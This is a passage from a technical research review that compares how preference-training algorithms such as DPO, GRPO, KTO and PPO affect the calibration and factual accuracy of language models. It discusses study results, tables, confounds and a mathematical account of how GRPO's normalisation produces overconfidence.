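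In the same study, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Moving it to the assistant's turn raised average confidence by 16 percentage points as measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 points by stated percentages, and 27 points by verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Calibration got worse on all three measures. The wording of the percentage question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which may have contributed.

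The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. It extends beyond small open models, too. GPT-5.2's confidence on MMLU rose by 8 to 22 points, depending on the measure. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, which requires no retraining.

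It is unclear whether preference training causes this effect. The researchers could not run the same test on base models, which have no assistant turn, and did not test models trained with SFT alone. Because of the effect, a study's choice of prompt can greatly change how much damage training appears to do, particularly when the model has to state its confidence.

### A study in which calibration improved

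*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reported that the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B was better calibrated than the base version, the opposite of the usual result. On GSM8K, ECE was 0.65 for the base version and 0.28 for the instruct version. Cataneo attributed the improvement to RLHF.

Cataneo did not specify whether the ECE figures use stated confidence or probabilities, or which prompt produced the confidence values. Most other studies measured probabilities, but even if this one measured stated confidence, that would not be enough to explain the conflict, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was also worse calibrated in instruct models.

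A change in accuracy alone could produce these numbers, even if the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If both models were always certain, a base model that solved 35% of the problems would have an ECE of 0.65, and an instruct model that solved 72% would have an ECE of 0.28. Cataneo gave no accuracy for either model, so this explanation is a guess. The base model may instead have been underconfident because it reasoned before answering, in which case sharpening would have improved its calibration.

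The prompts also complicate the result, because the study was mainly about whether models accept confidence estimates from an outside source, and the prompts included such estimates. When the inserted estimate was 25%, the instruct model reported 25% if told to repeat the number, 42% on average if asked to explain it first, and 65% if asked "How confident are you?" An ECE based on any of these answers would depend heavily on the wording. The result is weak evidence against the general pattern, since it comes from one small model and 500 problems, with an unspecified measure of confidence. It is still a reminder that a lower ECE can come from better answers alone.

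### Factual accuracy at each stage

Preference training seems to change factual recall much less than it changes confidence. *Tülu 3* (2024) trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the model scored 55.7% after SFT, 55.4% after DPO and 55.5% after RLVR. *Tülu 3* reports no TruthfulQA scores for this model because the team's evaluation setup could not run that test at this size.

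GPT-4's knowledge and truthfulness scores also changed differently after RLHF. According to OpenAI, the base and RLHF versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exam questions it tested. But on TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and improved greatly after RLHF. The model may have learned to avoid popular myths it already knew enough to reject. It may also have benefited from surface patterns in TruthfulQA's answers, or from seeing test questions during post-training, which OpenAI did not check for.

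Accuracy on MMLU rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points between the base and instruct models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested without the chat template. Sharpening can't explain this gain, because the researchers always scored the most probable letter, which sharpening doesn't change. The instruct models could have learned new facts or become better at following the test's format. The comparison doesn't separate the three developers' training stages, so the gain can't be attributed to preference optimization, and the PopQA scores suggest that SFT may account for much of it.

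### Why these comparisons can't rank the algorithms

Even the Zephyr models, the cleanest case, differ in more than their loss function. The DPO stage added further training, on preference pairs that the SFT stage didn't use. If those pairs favored answers the model already tended to give, PPO or KTO might have made it just as overconfident.

A lightly trained PPO model could look much better than a heavily trained DPO model even if the two algorithms were equally harmful at the same training strength. Developers seldom match training strength across models, and there is no agreed way to do it, since the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

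The order of the stages is another problem. RLVR barely changed the PopQA score of Tülu 3 405B, but it started from a model that had already gone through DPO, and it might have affected the SFT model differently. Similarly, if DPO has already pushed a model close to certainty, a later stage can't add much overconfidence, however biased its reward.

Developers could settle some of this by publishing calibration after each training stage, as OpenAI did in a simple form for GPT-4. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports or system cards for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found that none reported calibration. They note that they may have missed isolated cases, and their review dates from around May 2026, so it doesn't cover later releases. Outside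 researchers can measure calibration after each stage only for open models whose developers release every intermediate version.

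## Controlled comparisons of calibration

Training one model in several ways on the same data removes most of the differences that make released models hard to compare, but only a few such experiments measure calibration. In these experiments, SFT on correct answers produces far better calibration than GRPO or DPO. Differences among the preference algorithms are harder to establish, except for one caused by a single step in GRPO.

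### SFT, GRPO and DPO from one starting model

The most detailed comparison comes from Xie, Liu and Yao's *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with four billion parameters, using SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each. The data covered seven tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting news stories by topic), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), GSM8K, and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents.

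On the first four tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On the other three, the model wrote an answer and the researchers then asked it whether the answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
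|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on every task, which is solid support for Xie and colleagues' conclusion that it gives reliable confidence. Compared with the starting model, both GRPO and DPO lowered ECE on all seven tasks. GRPO raised AUROC on four tasks and lowered it on three, and its average AUROC barely changed. The paper's other conclusion, that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, is therefore mostly wrong if "degrade" means making the starting model worse.

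Only DPO's average AUROC fell, and almost all of the drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Its average over the other six tasks barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811. When GSM8K questions were grouped into deciles by the DPO model's confidence, its accuracy was 82% in the least confident decile. In each of the other nine deciles, accuracy was between 93% and 98%, with little relation to confidence.

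ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence, not because the models became more cautious. On the four classification tasks, average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.4% after either method, while accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.5% with GRPO and 87.5% with DPO. Xie and colleagues give the same explanation.

On TriviaQA without documents, the model was 98% confident before training in a group of answers of which only 34% were right. After GRPO, its confidence was close to zero in every group with accuracy up to 44%, then jumped to 96% in a group with accuracy of 67%. The jump follows from GRPO's reward, which was one point for a correct verdict on an answer and zero for a wrong one. The model maximizes its expected reward by always saying "No" to answers with a 44% chance of being right and always saying "Yes" to those with a 67% chance. It learned roughly which answers were more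 likely to be right than wrong, which raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.869, but the reward gave no incentive for intermediate confidence.

DPO has a similar problem, and its size depends on $\beta$. For a group of yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, where "Yes" is correct 60% of the time, SFT would converge to a probability of 0.6 for "Yes". DPO's target for $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the difference has to reach 8.1, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by more than 3,000. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the trained model's confidence in "Yes" would be 99.97%. With $\beta=1$, it would be exactly 60%. Some of the overconfidence that Xie and colleagues attribute to DPO's objective may therefore come from their choice of $\beta$, which they didn't vary.

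### What limits the comparison

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning with GRPO before these experiments. Its average confidence on the classification tasks started at 98.5%, which left little room for it to become more overconfident, so the experiments don't show how much GRPO or DPO would harm the calibration of a well-calibrated SFT model.

The SFT run is better understood as a repair of a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident, which is the use Xie and colleagues recommend. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they trained on the model's own correct answers instead of the datasets' answers. Training on the original GSM8K solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

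The repair also made confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that did so for a TriviaQA question only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because hardly any answers had intermediate confidence. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, it was 58%, and those lookups gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for every question.

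However, this SFT was unusually favorable to calibration because it trained the model by log loss on the same labels and yes-or-no verdicts whose probabilities the researchers later measured, using questions from the same benchmarks. Ordinary instruction data doesn't match the evaluation this closely, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT on general instruction datasets can worsen calibration on other tasks. The good result therefore applies to training by log loss on correct answers to similar questions, the case in which the maximum-likelihood argument predicts calibration.

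The DPO data was also unusual. Each pair matched the correct label with a random wrong one for classification tasks and verdicts, and a correct response with an empty string for GSM8K and TriviaQA answers. No human or AI judge chose between two plausible responses, so the data couldn't contain a preference for confident prose or familiar answers. The experiment is therefore a useful test of DPO with accurate labels, but weak evidence about DPO on ordinary preference data. Pairs with an empty rejected response also can't train a model to tell a sound solution from a flawed one.

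The experiment also does not establish that DPO calibrates better than GRPO, despite DPO's lower ECE. DPO ran at half the learning rate, with 16 pairs in each batch, while GRPO drew eight responses to each prompt and used a much smaller penalty coefficient, 0.001. Xie and colleagues also give only one result per method, and training runs vary. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), five DPO runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points in GSM8K accuracy. Such variation also affects ECE when a model is nearly always certain, because its ECE then rises and falls with its error rate. Averaging over seven tasks reduces the noise, but a gap of 0.018 between two single runs is still weak evidence.

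### Comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't

SFT also beat GRPO in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (January 2026). Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages to classify as safe or unsafe. They tested the models on unseen examples from the same dataset and on a related dataset. For CommonsenseQA, the related dataset was OpenBookQA, which contains science questions. For OpenAI Moderation, it was XSTest, which contains both safe prompts that look unsafe and truly unsafe ones. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its final label. Each cell in the table gives ECE and then the error rate, averaged over the three model sizes.

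| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.226 / 0.250 | 0.074 / 0.237 | 0.187 / 0.202 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.123 / 0.137 | 0.046 / 0.131 | 0.077 / 0.089 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.193 / 0.207 | 0.042 / 0.136 | 0.113 / 0.115 |
| XSTest | 0.189 / 0.202 | 0.090 / 0.170 | 0.153 / 0.154 |

SFT had a lower ECE than GRPO for every model size on every test, including the two datasets the models weren't trained on. GRPO again reduced ECE in all 12 cases, but its ECE stayed close to its error rate, which is the ECE of a model that is always certain, so most of the reduction came from higher accuracy. The GRPO models were more accurate than the SFT models by about 3 percentage points on average.

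GRPO and SFT differed in more than their objectives. The GRPO models could reason before giving a label, while the SFT models learned to give the label immediately. GRPO also used five times the learning rate and four times as many epochs, and had no KL penalty. For both methods, Yaldiz and colleagues picked the checkpoint that scored best on the test set, which makes the reported results somewhat better than they would be on fresh questions.

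Reasoning probably matters most of these differences, and two further experiments in the same paper show why. First, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before any of this training. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the responses gave the final label a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence.

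Second, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that had led to another label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability near 1. So when the model writes its label, it is mostly copying the conclusion already in the reasoning. The label's probability measures how clearly the preceding text points to an answer. Any doubt about the answer would appear earlier, in how often separate attempts reach different conclusions.

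The comparison therefore partly measures how reasoning affects label probabilities. Agreement among sampled answers would have been a fairer measure of the GRPO models' confidence, but Yaldiz and colleagues didn't test it. In Xie and colleagues' classification tasks, no chain of reasoning came before the label, yet average confidence after GRPO was 99.4%, so reasoning can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

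Yaldiz and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the GRPO models after training. Platt scaling reduced ECE on OpenAI Moderation from 0.122 to 0.062 for the smallest model and from 0.110 to 0.078 for the middle one, but left the largest at 0.107. Isotonic regression, which maps confidence through a fitted step function that never decreases, brought all three below 0.05. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much useful information this recovered.

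### How one division makes GRPO overconfident

Neither comparison isolates a feature of an algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) does, by training models to predict events that are truly uncertain. The model states a probability $\hat p$ of an event, and its reward is the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is $\log\hat p$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so an algorithm that maximizes the reward should produce a calibrated model.

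Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability between 0 and 1. The minimal "language model" chose a single token that stood for a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained it with PPO, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also ran GRPO without that division. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells, with outcomes taken from a real CRISPR gene-editing study.

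| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene experiment | AUROC, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, ordinary GRPO pushed every prediction to 0.99 where the true probability was above one half and to 0.01 where it was below. All four methods had the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether each prediction rounds to "yes" or "no". AUROC fell because the model gave the same 0.99 to events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, and rescaling the predictions can't separate those events again.

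For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. GRPO scores both against the same observed outcome.

1. If the event happens, the prediction of 0.7 earns $\log 0.7=-0.357$ and the prediction of 0.9 earns $\log 0.9=-0.105$. The bolder prediction wins by 0.252.

2. If the event doesn't happen, they earn $\log 0.3=-1.204$ and $\log 0.1=-2.303$. The bolder prediction loses by 1.099.

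3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the two, which leaves the bolder prediction with an advantage of $+0.126$ in the first case and $-0.549$ in the second. Its average advantage is $0.7\times0.126-0.3\times0.549=-0.077$, so training would correctly make it less likely.

4. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards. That is 0.126 in the first case and 0.549 in the second, so the advantages become exactly $+1$ and $-1$. The average is now $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, and training makes the bolder prediction more likely.

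A bold prediction often scores slightly better than a more cautious one and occasionally scores much worse. The division makes these gains and losses equal in size, so only their frequency matters. Once predictions of 0.9 are common, 0.99 is favored over 0.9 for the same reason, and this continues until the model reaches the most extreme prediction available.

In larger groups the effect is weaker but points the same way. Write $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ for the reward when the event does and doesn't happen. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average rewards over the model's predictions in those cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ the typical standard deviations within a group. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage GRPO assigns to a prediction is approximately

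$$\frac{p\left(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\right)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\left(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\right)}{\sigma_0}.$$

Without the two denominators, this is the true advantage. When predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal and the division adds no bias. As predictions cluster above one half, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$, because $\log(1-\hat p)$ falls steeply near 1. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain. This pushes predictions higher, which increases $\sigma_0$ further relative to $\sigma_1$ and worsens the bias.

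Clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO, made almost no difference. Bereket and Leskovec got nearly the same results with clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.001 and with no clipping. Their calculations show a similar bias when the reward is a Brier score, though they didn't train a model with that reward.

The gene experiment exaggerates the practical harm of GRPO because the researchers evaluated it after the same number of steps as the other algorithms, although its reward on validation data had started to fall early in training. They wanted to see where GRPO would end up. A developer who stopped training at the best validation score would presumably have had a less overconfident model.

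This is the clearest evidence that an algorithm can change calibration by itself, since the starting model, data and reward stayed the same and removing one division fixed the miscalibration. But PPO and RLOO were calibrated here because the reward was a proper scoring rule, and they may not be calibrated under other rewards. Xie, Yaldiz and their colleagues rewarded correct answers, which pushes any of these algorithms toward certainty, so GRPO's division is probably not the main reason for the overconfidence they found.

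Changing the reward can reverse the ranking of SFT and reinforcement learning. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. GRPO with a logarithmic reward for accurate scores did better than SFT. But such rewards don't always improve every measure. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning with confidence rewards improved ECE and Brier scores but worsened AUROC.

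### KTO, ORPO, IPO and SimPO

For the other preference losses, almost all the evidence comes from the baselines in one paper. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) proposed a variant of DPO and compared it with existing methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All methods started from the same SFT model. The preference data mixed human labels for dialogue and summaries with AI-ranked answers to math, reasoning and factual questions.

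| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.112 |
| DPO | 0.101 |
| IPO | 0.102 |
| KTO | 0.104 |
| SimPO | 0.106 |
| ORPO | 0.108 |

In Abas and colleagues' comparison, the five preference losses differ in ECE by only 0.007 at most, and all five have a lower ECE than SFT. When they deliberately reversed 10% of the labels on GSM8K, DPO's ECE rose by 0.017, more than twice that range. Abas and colleagues write that the two methods without a reference model, ORPO and SimPO, have reduced calibration, but the differences between these methods and the other three are within the same 0.007. IPO shows no advantage over DPO, although theory predicts one when each pair has a single label.

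This ranking is unreliable because the confidence values may not be the models' own. Abas and colleagues calculated ECE from a separate verifier's probabilities that individual claims were correct, together with confidence signals from an AI judge. A method could therefore score well if models trained with it wrote answers that were easy for the verifier to assess, even if the models' own token probabilities were badly calibrated. The paper also gives 0.101 as both DPO's average ECE over all tasks and its ECE on GSM8K alone, so it is unclear whether the comparison covers all tasks or only GSM8K.

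The same paper contains a rare comparison of PPO with DPO. Among answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1, the calibration error was 7.9 percentage points for PPO and 9.2 for DPO, and PPO was also slightly better in the three lower-confidence groups. That agrees with the prediction that a regularized reward model makes PPO less overconfident than DPO. The doubts about the confidence measure apply here too, and the paper doesn't report AUROC for any method.

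Papers that propose ways to repair calibration don't provide a controlled comparison of the algorithms. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, tests its method on four released models that it describes as trained with either RLHF or DPO, so it has no results for KTO, ORPO, IPO or SimPO.

No published experiment appears to have trained one SFT model on the same human preference pairs with PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO, IPO and SimPO, and then measured ECE and AUROC on factual questions using the models' token probabilities, sampled confidence or stated confidence. Nor has anyone compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of how far training moves the model. There is therefore very little evidence that any of these methods produces better calibration than another. The evidence is better for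 a difference between training on correct answers with log loss and training on a reward or preference for correct answers, though the size of that difference depends on $\beta$, the starting model and whether the model reasons before it answers.

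## Controlled comparisons of factual accuracy

Researchers have compared preference optimization algorithms on factual accuracy more often than on calibration. KTO does best somewhat more often than the other algorithms, but the rankings change with the starting model and the labels. Some of the apparent gains in accuracy probably come from longer answers or a different style.

### Four algorithms on LLaMA-7B

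The broadest comparison is by Janiak and colleagues, who presented it at an EACL student workshop in March 2026. They started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with SFT on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They then trained separate copies of that SFT model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same preference data, which covered about 9,700 general instructions and 10,800 safety prompts. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using PPO's reward model to select the response.

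A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The factuality score is the share of answers it rated at least as factual as the reference, and the conciseness score is calculated the same way. The familiar test has 1,033 AlpacaFarm instructions that the models hadn't trained on. The first shifted test, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions that are less like the training data. Each cell gives the result at a sampling temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, followed by the result at 1.0.

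| Method | Factuality, familiar test | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Gap | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.761 / 0.740 | 0.620 / 0.605 | 0.141 / 0.135 | 0.534 / 0.487 |
| PPO | 0.762 / 0.776 | 0.589 / 0.589 | 0.173 / 0.188 | 0.584 / 0.561 |
| DPO | 0.779 / 0.765 | 0.634 / 0.662 | 0.146 / 0.103 | 0.317 / 0.256 |
| KTO | 0.783 / 0.797 | 0.658 / 0.669 | 0.125 / 0.128 | 0.378 / 0.319 |
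| ORPO | 0.803 / 0.776 | 0.642 / 0.621 | 0.160 / 0.155 | 0.530 / 0.441 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.787 / 0.756 | 0.640 / 0.626 | 0.147 / 0.130 | 0.463 / 0.335 |

On the familiar test, the four algorithms score within about 4 points of each other. On AlpacaEval, KTO scores highest at both temperatures and PPO lowest. With 805 instructions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the random choice of instructions could easily explain KTO's lead over DPO, but not its lead of 7 to 8 points over PPO.

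Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO "excel in factual accuracy", based partly on their gaps. But the gap measures only how far a model's score falls between the two tests, so a model that did equally badly on both would have a gap of zero. At temperature 0.1, ORPO has a larger gap than DPO even though it scores higher on both tests. They also describe SFT as generalizing worst, yet its gap is smaller than PPO's and ORPO's at both temperatures.

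Scores varied noticeably by algorithm on only one of the other two shifted tests. On a set of harder instructions, KTO and DPO again led at temperature 0.1, with 84% and 83%, against 77% for ORPO and 75% for PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, all four algorithms scored between 82.8% and 83.2%. The summaries had a different grader, a small classifier that checks for claims the original post doesn't support. It measures faithfulness but not completeness.

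### Length as a confound

Janiak and colleagues count completeness toward factuality when they grade instructions, which can favor longer answers. On AlpacaEval at temperature 1.0, the factuality ranking of the six methods is the reverse of their conciseness ranking, except that DPO and KTO are swapped. Length may not have caused the higher scores, since more detailed answers may also be more accurate. But the same pattern would appear if all six methods were equally accurate and some wrote more.

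An inconsistency in the paper makes the length explanation more plausible. For PPO at temperature 0.1, an appendix table lists factuality on AlpacaEval as 0.657 and conciseness as 0.171, while the main results list 0.589 and 0.584. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix figures may come from an older AlpacaFarm PPO model, which the paper describes as strongly inclined to long answers. If so, a wordy PPO model and a brief one differ in factuality by almost 7 points, as much as KTO and PPO do in the main results.

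The paper's human validation can't settle this, because the annotators applied the same criteria as the judge. The judge's instructions also include a strange worked example, which rates a long, invented etymology of the word "dish" as more factual than a shorter answer. (The shorter answer is wrong too, and the instructions may be a translation from Polish, so the original example may have made more sense.)

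An algorithm's effect on answer length also varies between models. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, compared response lengths across four settings and found that no method consistently produced longer or shorter answers. On AlpacaEval's instructions, DPO made a Mistral SFT model's answers 62% longer but made those of Llama 3 8B Instruct 2% shorter. So even if DPO and KTO benefited from longer answers on LLaMA-7B, they might not on another model.

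The training settings differed too. Janiak and colleagues set the learning rate for PPO at ten times the rate for DPO and KTO, and the rate for ORPO at eight times. They adjusted PPO's penalty to keep its KL divergence below 6, because the model refused too many harmless requests above that. For DPO and KTO they set $\beta$ at 0.1 and 0.5 but didn't report the resulting KL divergence, and ORPO doesn't use a reference model. PPO's low score might therefore reflect a tighter limit on training. The reward model alone can't explain the low score, since best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model and scored 4 to 5 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval.

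Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on a recent model. The closest attempt is by Karouzos and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested it on news summaries. An AI judge preferred the model's summary to the human one 59% of the time after GRPO, 51% after KTO, 38% after DPO and 35% after ORPO. KTO again did better than DPO on text unlike the training data. But the judge assessed overall quality, so these results don't show which model made fewer factual errors.

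### Comparisons on TruthfulQA

The earlier comparisons mostly used TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. They disagree even on whether preference training helps.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses (SFT), then trained the resulting model separately with PPO and DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the models and both algorithms. (This is presumably a relative fall, such as from 40% to 30%, since the paper also calls the decrease slight.) SFT caused most of the fall, so the choice between PPO and DPO had little to do with it.

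Some of that fall may have come from the answer format. The models had to repeat the correct option, and the smallest model failed to repeat any option on 8% of questions even before training. Li and colleagues don't report this failure rate after training. In the one sample reply they print, the model gives the number of the right option followed by the text of a wrong one.

Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT loss. They trained three versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labeled comparisons. *SimPO* compared nine methods in four settings, then repeated one setting with new labels. Both papers used the original multiple-choice scoring, which measures the share of probability that a model assigns to the true answers. In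 the table, "own responses" means the starting model generated the training responses and the named reward model ranked them.

| Source | Starting model | Preference data | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 43.7 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 45.1 | – | – |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B base | UltraFeedback | – | 51.2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
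| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | – | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 | – | – |
| *SimPO* | Mistral 7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 40.4 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 56.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| *SimPO* | Mistral 7B Instruct | Own responses, PairRM | 66.8 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 68.4 |
| *SimPO* | Llama 3 8B after SFT | UltraFeedback | 45.3 | 53.5 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 |
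| *SimPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own responses, PairRM | 51.7 | 59.0 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 60.7 |
| *SimPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own responses, ArmoRM | 51.7 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 63.9 |

Of the four methods that appear in every row, KTO ranks first in five of the eight rows, DPO in two and IPO in one. KTO scores just under one point higher than DPO on average, but lower in three rows. DPO's rank ranges from first to last.

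The last two rows differ mainly in the reward model that ranked the responses, and this change was enough to reorder the algorithms. From best to worst, the order was DPO, KTO, IPO, ORPO with PairRM's labels and IPO, ORPO, DPO, KTO with ArmoRM's.

SimPO has the best score in all three Llama rows, by 2 to 6 points, which looks like a real advantage on that model family, but on Mistral 7B after SFT it is 6 points behind KTO. The comparison comes from the team that invented SimPO. They tried four learning rates for every method, which is more careful tuning than most such papers report, but they searched 12 combinations of SimPO's other two settings and only three values of $\beta$ for DPO and KTO.

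The first and fourth rows allow a comparison between the two papers, since both start from Mistral 7B with SFT on the UltraChat dialogue dataset and use UltraFeedback preferences. KTO scores 45.9 in one and 56.6 in the other, while DPO scores 44.8 and 53.1. These differences are about twice the spread between algorithms in Saeidi and colleagues' results. Saeidi and colleagues used batches 16 times smaller than the other paper's, and one learning rate and one $\beta$ for every method instead of searching over values.

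Skipping SFT also affected scores more than the choice of algorithm did. Mistral scored 5 to 11 points higher when Saeidi and colleagues applied preference training directly to the base model than when they applied it after SFT.

They also report that IPO and KTO beat SFT by 17.5 points when training started from the Mistral instruct model. But *SimPO* reports a score of 66.8 for what is apparently the same instruct model before any further training, almost the same as its score after IPO or KTO. The gap probably arose because additional SFT on UltraChat lowered the model's score to 49.5, while preference training hardly changed it.

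### What TruthfulQA can no longer show

A rise in these scores doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more truthful. In *SimPO*'s setting with Llama 3 8B after SFT, all nine methods raised TruthfulQA scores by 8 to 14 points. MMLU accuracy was 64.9% before and between 64.0% and 65.0% after, so the models evidently hadn't learned much. As with GPT-4, they may have become better at rejecting myths, which would be a real gain, but there are three less favorable explanations.

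1. The models may have seen the questions. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models could have met it in pretraining. UltraFeedback's creators also included TruthfulQA's own questions among their prompts, and other researchers later released copies without them. If the copies in these two studies still contained the questions, the models practiced on the test. *SimPO* itself suggests that its preference data may contain examples that emphasize truthfulness.

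2. The scoring mixes truthfulness with confidence. Suppose a model gives the true answers 60% of the probability on 60 questions out of 100, and 40% on the rest. Its score is 52. If training makes it completely certain of whichever side it already favored, the score rises to 60 without a single change of mind. A model that favored the truth on only 40 questions would fall from 48 to 40. An algorithm that sharpens probabilities can therefore look more or less truthful depending on where the model started.

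3. The models may have picked up a style, such as the frequent denials that helped Namjoo and colleagues' classifier spot true answers. None of these comparisons used their reduced set of questions.

TruthfulQA also has only 817 questions, so the standard error of one score is up to 1.7 points, and many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Comparing methods on the same questions cancels some of this error.

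### Newer tests of factual accuracy

No published study appears to have compared these algorithms on SimpleQA. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are narrower, and in most of them the choice of algorithm is a secondary question.

*InFact* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B with both PPO and DPO to give correct and informative answers, and tested it on TriviaQA, PopQA, TruthfulQA and Natural Questions. The difference between the algorithms wasn't statistically significant, so the team used only DPO for larger models because it required less compute. Because both the training and the tests concerned facts, this comparison is better evidence of how PPO and DPO affect factual accuracy than a judge's ratings of responses to general instructions, but it covers only one very small model.

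*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ORPO with its own variant of KTO on geographical facts. The KTO variant did better overall but was about one point behind on questions about relations between places. The paper attributes the gap to unusually clean data for those questions, since KTO's main advantage is its tolerance of noisy labels.

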